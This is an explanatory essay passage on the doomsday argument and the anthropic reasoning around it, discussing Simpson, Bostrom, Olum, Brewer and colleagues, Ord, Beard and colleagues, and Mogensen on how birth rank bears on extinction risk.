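### Simpson's many urns

Fergus Simpson, a cosmologist at the University of Barcelona, went back to using birth ranks. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) wanted a version of the doomsday argument that would work even for people who accept the self-indication assumption, which cancels the ordinary version.

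Simpson's first premise is that you are a typical observer, and he argues for it in four steps. Your blood type and country of birth are probably common ones. If amnesia made you forget your country, you should think it more likely that you came from a populous one. If humans had settled other planets, you should favor populous planets in the same way. The same reasoning should apply even if the people on those planets had evolved there independently.

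These steps are reasonable for observers who already exist in different places, but none of them concerns people not yet born. Simpson asks sceptics why their position in space should be representative when their position in time is not. Leslie had already given a possible answer, that the number of future people may not yet be settled.

Simpson then imagines many urns, each standing for a planet and holding balls numbered from 1 in order of birth. Someone pours all the balls into one large urn and draws a ball with the number r. The chance that a drawn ball came from a particular planet's urn is proportional to N, the number of balls that urn held. But the chance that a ball from that urn has the number r is 1/N, so the two effects cancel.

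What doesn't cancel is the evidence about urns in general. In one of Simpson's examples, 20 balls lie in ten urns, and one possible arrangement has five times as many balls numbered 3 as another. Drawing a 3 favours the first arrangement by five to one. In general, an arrangement with a small average number of balls per urn contains more urns for the same total, and so more balls with any given low number. In symbols, if G is a possible distribution of civilisation sizes and μ is its average size, then

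$$p(N \mid r) \propto \int \frac{p(N \mid G)}{\mu(G)}\, \pi(G)\, dG \quad \text{for } N \ge r$$

where π(G) is the prior probability of that distribution. Simpson assumes that civilisation sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few groups are far larger than the rest, as with cities. He gives every tenfold range of the minimum size equal prior probability. The result is

$$p(N \mid r) = \frac{r}{N^2}$$

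which makes the chance of at least B more births r/(r + B). This is Gott's formula again, with births instead of years.

The doomsday shift arises in this calculation only because you are uncertain how large civilisations tend to be. If you knew the distribution of their sizes, μ would be a constant and your birth rank would only rule out totals smaller than itself.

The claim that the result survives the self-indication assumption depends on Simpson holding his beliefs about the total number of observers fixed while he varies the size of civilisations. Suppose that civilisations produce 200 billion people each in one possible universe and 20 trillion in another. If both universes have the same total population, the first has 100 times as many civilisations, and so 100 times as many people who are the 117 billionth of their kind. Your rank then favours small civilisations by a factor of 100.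 Suppose instead that the same number of planets give rise to civilisations in both universes. Each of these planets has exactly one 117 billionth person, so both universes have equally many people in your position, and under the self-indication assumption your rank favours neither. The second supposition seems more natural, because the number of planets that produce intelligent life depends on things like chemistry and the supply of suitable stars. It is hard to see why more planets would do so if civilisations die young.

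### From births to 0.2% a year

Simpson took r to be 100 billion, allowed it to be three times larger or smaller, and assumed 140 million births a year. Dividing 140 million by 100 billion gives a risk of 0.14% for the first year, and allowing for the uncertainty in r raises it to about 0.17%. He put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13%, which also averages about 0.17% a year. He rounded this to 0.2% and concluded that the risk "currently exceeds 0.2%", which is more than his calculation supports. With 117 billion births so far and 130 million a year, the first year's risk would be 0.11%.

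He counted all births, and warned against starting the count at a recent landmark such as the invention of nuclear weapons. We can see only the landmarks that humanity has already passed, so we can always pick a recent one and conclude that the end is near. The warning also applies to Wells's half-life, because civilisation has no obvious starting date. People lived roughly 2.7 billion people-centuries between 1950 and 2009, so starting the count in 1950 would have given civilisation a half-life of about 40 years at the 2009 population, instead of 126.

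Later readers have disagreed about what Simpson's yearly figure of 0.2% measures. Simpson calls it a risk of global catastrophe in his abstract and conclusion, but a risk of extinction in his results section. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, read it as a 20% probability that we will not survive the next century. Aird noted that the abstract's wording suggests global catastrophe instead.

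The derivation estimates the risk of extinction, because N is the total number of people who will ever be born, and a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not end births. Under Simpson's formula, the yearly risk falls as humanity survives, so the risk over a century is nearer 14% than 20%. Simpson counts all future observers on Earth, whether or not they are *Homo sapiens*, so the 14% is the chance that no observers of any kind succeed us.

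## Do existential risk researchers count the argument as evidence?

Existential risk researchers mostly don't count the doomsday argument as evidence. The clearest example is Nick Bostrom, who has defended the argument against many objections but leaves it out of his own estimate. His 2002 survey, *Existential Risks*, describes two ways of estimating humanity's chances. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and add up the probabilities. The indirect way starts from general features of our situation and needs fewer guesses about future technology. The doomsday argument is indirect, as are the arguments from the absence of visible aliens and from the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

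Bostrom accepts that the doomsday argument may be sound in theory, but says that some of its conditions don't hold for us and that applying it to our case "would be a mistake". Later in the same paper, he says he thinks it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. If he followed his own advice, he didn't use birth ranks to reach that figure. The figure is also hard to compare with Leslie's 30% for five centuries, because Bostrom sets no time limit and counts any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as a disaster, including a technological standstill that people survive.

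### Who belongs in the reference class?

Bostrom mainly doubts whether the people of the far future belong in the same reference class as you. Leslie thought the choice of class was fairly harmless. He argued that we can decide whether our much-modified descendants count as human, just as someone counting the red balls in an urn can decide where red shades into orange. Bostrom replies in *The Doomsday Argument* that some choices lead to absurd results. If your class contains only people born on or after the day you were born, you are among its first members and should expect the end very soon. Leslie answers, crediting Carter, that no alarming conclusion follows, because the prior probability of humanity ending in the very week of your birth is tiny.

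But a low prior can't reconcile two classes that give different answers to the same question. Bostrom's example is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this group will die out exactly when humanity does, and you give a 25% probability to that happening before 2100. For illustration, let the alternative be another 10,000 years at the present birth rate. The total number of humans ever born is then about 11 times larger if we survive, which raises the 25% to 79%. Now assume that 2 billion people so far have known about Crick and Watson, and that a quarter of future people will. The total for that class is about 74 times larger if we survive, which raises the same 25% to 96%.

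Bostrom's proposed solution, in the later chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, is to reason about observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. He imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin in an empty world. On tails it creates one person, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. If each hour counts as one observer-moment, tails produces two moments and heads produces four. In each case, there is exactly one moment in which someone knows they have a black beard. If all the moments belong to the same reference class, seeing a black beard has a probability of 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads. Seeing one therefore lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, the same kind of shift toward fewer observers that the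 doomsday argument makes.

The shift disappears if someone who has seen their black beard belongs to a different class from people who are still in the dark or have white beards. Everyone in that class sees a black beard however the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at one half. Bostrom sees nothing irrational in this choice. Similarly, you may put yourself in a different class from people a million years from now, who may have different concerns and even different kinds of brain. If you do, your early birth rank is not evidence against their existence.

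He doesn't recommend always using the narrowest possible class. In a large enough universe, some observers will get any given experimental result by chance, and we can test theories about such a universe only by counting ourselves among observers whose results differ from ours. He therefore calls the doomsday argument inconclusive rather than refuted, since people who prefer a very wide class will accept the shift, although a narrower class lets them decline it.

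The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, is unconvinced by the objection that the doomsday argument's reference class is hard to justify, because all reasoning from frequencies has to put cases into classes and often faces the same problem. That is true, but in most other fields we can test which classes work. An insurer can check whether grouping drivers by age or by type of car better predicts accidents. We can't run a similar test of whether we belong in the same class as people living in the year 1,000,000.

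### The factor that cancels

A different reply leaves the class alone and changes the prior. Dennis Dieks proposed it in 1992, and Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, developed it. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to N, the number of people it contains. Your birth rank then favours it in proportion to 1/N, so

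$$P(H \mid \text{you exist with rank } r) \propto P(H) \times N \times \frac{1}{N} = P(H)$$

for any hypothesis with at least r people. Take the earlier example in which Doom Soon means 200 billion births, Doom Late means 20 trillion, and the prior for Doom Soon is 5%. Your existence moves the odds on Doom Soon from 1 to 19 to 1 to 1,900. Your birth rank multiplies them by 100 and brings them back to 1 to 19. The risk of extinction is again whatever you thought it was from studying wars, diseases and asteroids.

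Olum defends the extra factor with a thought experiment. Many volunteers wait separately while an experimenter tosses a coin. She picks ten of them at random on heads or a thousand on tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. If she picks you, tails becomes 100 times as likely as heads, because it gave you 100 times the chance of being picked. If you then see that your room number is 10 or lower, the odds return to even. The doomsday argument works only in another version, where the experimenter has promised you a room however the coin lands. She can't have promised that to all thousand people, because she picks only ten on heads. Olum sees no reason to think that you, unlike most people in a long human future, were guaranteed to exist.

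He also describes a strange consequence of the doomsday argument, adapted from Bostrom. Astronomers learn that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and badly damaging the Earth without killing everyone. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space if the star explodes and to stay at home otherwise. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a million, the argument turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an explosion into odds of about 110,000 to 1 against it, even if the star has already exploded and its light is still on the way. Leslie is willing to accept such results. Bostrom's narrower reference classes and the self-indication assumption both avoid them.

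Bostrom nevertheless rejects the self-indication assumption because of a case he calls the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory down to two candidates. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other a universe with a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment will decide between them, but a philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the assumption already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe and had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the philosopher could still put the odds at a thousand to one for the larger.

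Olum would agree with the philosopher if the two theories really were about equally likely beforehand. But he suggests they may not be, because theories with enormous universes may deserve lower priors. If a stranger asked you for a dollar and promised ten tomorrow, you would refuse. You would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust in him must shrink as the promise grows. If a theory's prior likewise shrinks in inverse proportion to its number of observers, this cancels the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

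This defence could undo Olum's main result. If the prior for a long human future should also shrink in proportion to its population, that penalty cancels the factor N, leaving the 1/N from birth rank, and the doomsday shift returns. Olum needs a reason to penalise large universes but not long futures. He may have one, because we can estimate the chance of a long future from the dangers humanity faces, but we have much less evidence for comparing final theories of physics. The assumption remains contested, though, and *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* finds the arguments for it flawed or inconclusive.

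Bostrom's narrow reference classes and Olum's extra factor rest on incompatible views about what a person can infer from their own existence, but either one leaves the ordinary estimate of extinction risk unchanged. Researchers who think one of the two is right therefore don't need to decide which before estimating the risk.

### Keeping the 1/N

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, two statisticians and an astronomer, reject both ways of avoiding the argument's conclusion. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, they imagine a reasoner called Alice who considers everything she knows about herself, including her birth rank k. They multiply the probability that a person exactly like Alice exists by the probability that, of all N humans, she is the one doing the reasoning. Only the kth human can match Alice's description, so the first probability is the same tiny constant ε for every N of at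 least k. The second is 1/N, so the likelihood is ε/N and Leslie's update follows.

They argue that without the second probability, Alice would learn far too much from merely existing. In one of their models, she would become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, even if she had spent her whole life in a cell. This is the same mistake the presumptuous philosopher makes, and they think avoiding it is worth accepting a doomsday shift.

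They consider this a small drawback because 1/N only "mildly downweights" very large totals, but the size of the effect depends on which totals are compared. The factor between 200 billion and 20 trillion births is 100, which was enough to raise a 5% risk to 84%. A factor that large is mild only for someone whose prior is already very firm. In their own example, the same rule would favour a small past population if the last human alive knew that she was the last. They accept this inference and point out that she would have plenty of other evidence about the past to outweigh it. We have much less evidence about the future, so the rule can change our estimates more.

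They disagree directly with Bostrom about the reference class. Widening it from *Homo sapiens* to the genus *Homo* gives Alice a higher birth rank and a longer forecast, but that forecast is for the genus and offers no extra comfort about our own species. Narrowing the class is a mistake, in their view, if it leaves out part of what the question is about. Someone who wants to know how many humans will live after us can't exclude those humans, just as someone who wants to know what share of the British population is Welsh can't exclude the rest of Britain. Bostrom could answer that his narrow class isn't meant to show how many future humans there will be, and that this is its advantage.

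### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). He separates natural dangers from human-made ones because we have a long record of surviving the natural ones.

In Ord's 2019 paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, the limit of 0.007% a year came from a cutoff of one in a million. With a cutoff of one in ten, the limit for our species falls to 1 in 87,000 a year. The genus *Homo* has lasted about ten times as long, so the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. His estimate for all natural risks together is 1 in 10,000 a century.

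No such record exists for engineered diseases or advanced AI, so Ord judges these dangers one at a time. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten, more than half of his total, and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. These are personal judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

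This calculation doesn't require a birth rank, and adding one would change the answer enormously. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and that, if we avoid it, a thousand times as many people will live in total. The Carter-Leslie update would then raise the probability of extinction from one in six to 99.5%. Because the update is so large, leaving the argument out is a substantial commitment, even for a researcher who never discusses it.

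Ord's method can't entirely avoid questions about observers either. Bostrom warned in *Existential Risks* that any observers will find that their ancestors survived, even if life on most planets is destroyed before intelligence evolves. Our survival so far may therefore be weaker evidence of low natural risk than it seems. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues thought this bias was unlikely to affect their limits much. One reason to agree is that if natural disasters usually ended species like ours early, most people would live early in their species' history, and we are 200,000 years into ours. But this reply treats us as typical observers, just as the doomsday argument does. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can defend the survival record more easily. The expected number of species that reach our age is proportional to the chance of surviving that long, so the record counts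 in full as evidence, and the assumption also cancels the doomsday argument's shift towards earlier extinction.

### A place in the prior

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded the methods behind them from very low to high. They graded the doomsday argument and similar analytical arguments high for accessibility, since anyone can apply them without data or a research team, but very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness to decision-makers. They noted that people who use the doomsday argument seldom show how their answer varies with their assumptions, although they could.

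These grades are informal, and a method that is hard to use well can still be valid. Beard and colleagues still allow such arguments a role in setting priors. Evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior can decide the result, whereas in most sciences data soon overwhelm a poor prior.

They cite Leslie as an example, although he worked in the opposite order, starting with the dangers and then adjusting for birth rank. Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way, as long as each piece of evidence is counted once. This is easy to get wrong when using published estimates. Leslie's 30% already includes the doomsday argument, so anyone who starts from it and then adjusts for birth rank has counted the argument twice.

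### Doomsday from importance

Mogensen thinks the original argument fails but a similar one succeeds. He starts from the belief, common among people who worry about existential risk, that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that humanity will be much safer if it survives. If so, people alive now are extremely important, because they can affect whether trillions of others live. Being among the most important 0.01% of all humans would be much more surprising than being among the most important 10%.

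In his example, 10 billion people live during the dangerous period, and they are more important than anyone else. If humanity dies out during the period, 100 billion people will ever have lived, and the important ones are 10% of them. If humanity survives, the total is 100 trillion, and the important ones are 0.01%. Learning that you are one of the important people favours extinction by a factor of 1,000, which raises a 5% risk to 98%.

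These are the same numbers as in the original argument, so Mogensen has to explain why your importance is evidence when your birth rank isn't. He says that before you know your birth rank, you know that you are here now, in a place and time that one person occupies whether or not humanity survives. If there are 1,000 times as many humans, a random human is 1,000 times less likely to be in that exact spot. This favours extinction by a factor of 1,000, which the self-indication assumption cancels. Your birth rank then adds no evidence, because anyone in a spot that is occupied on both hypotheses must be among the first 100 billion people. But being here now doesn't imply that you are important. Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence, and that the self-indication assumption can't cancel it because it has already cancelled the evidence from your being here now.

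This seems wrong on Mogensen's own numbers. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10% whether humanity dies out or survives, because the important people are the same 10 billion in both cases and all of them are among the first 100 billion. Learning that you are important therefore doesn't change the odds of extinction. Mogensen is right that your location doesn't imply your importance, but a fact that doesn't follow from what you already know is still useless as evidence if, given that knowledge, it is equally likely on both hypotheses.

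Mogensen also says that the result would be different if you learned of your importance before your location. Bayes' rule doesn't allow that, since the same evidence must lead to the same probabilities in any order. When all the evidence is included, the shift towards extinction is a factor of 1,000, and the self-indication assumption cancels all of it. Someone who rejects that assumption is left with the original doomsday argument, and being important gives them no further reason for pessimism.

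Mogensen leans towards avoiding his conclusion in another way, by doubting that we can affect the long-run future at all. If we can't, we aren't unusually important and the argument doesn't apply. He acknowledges that this might make efforts to prevent extinction a lower priority. If the inference fails for the reason above, it gives us no grounds for doubting our influence, and we can judge that influence by what asteroid surveys, arms treaties and laboratory safety rules achieve.
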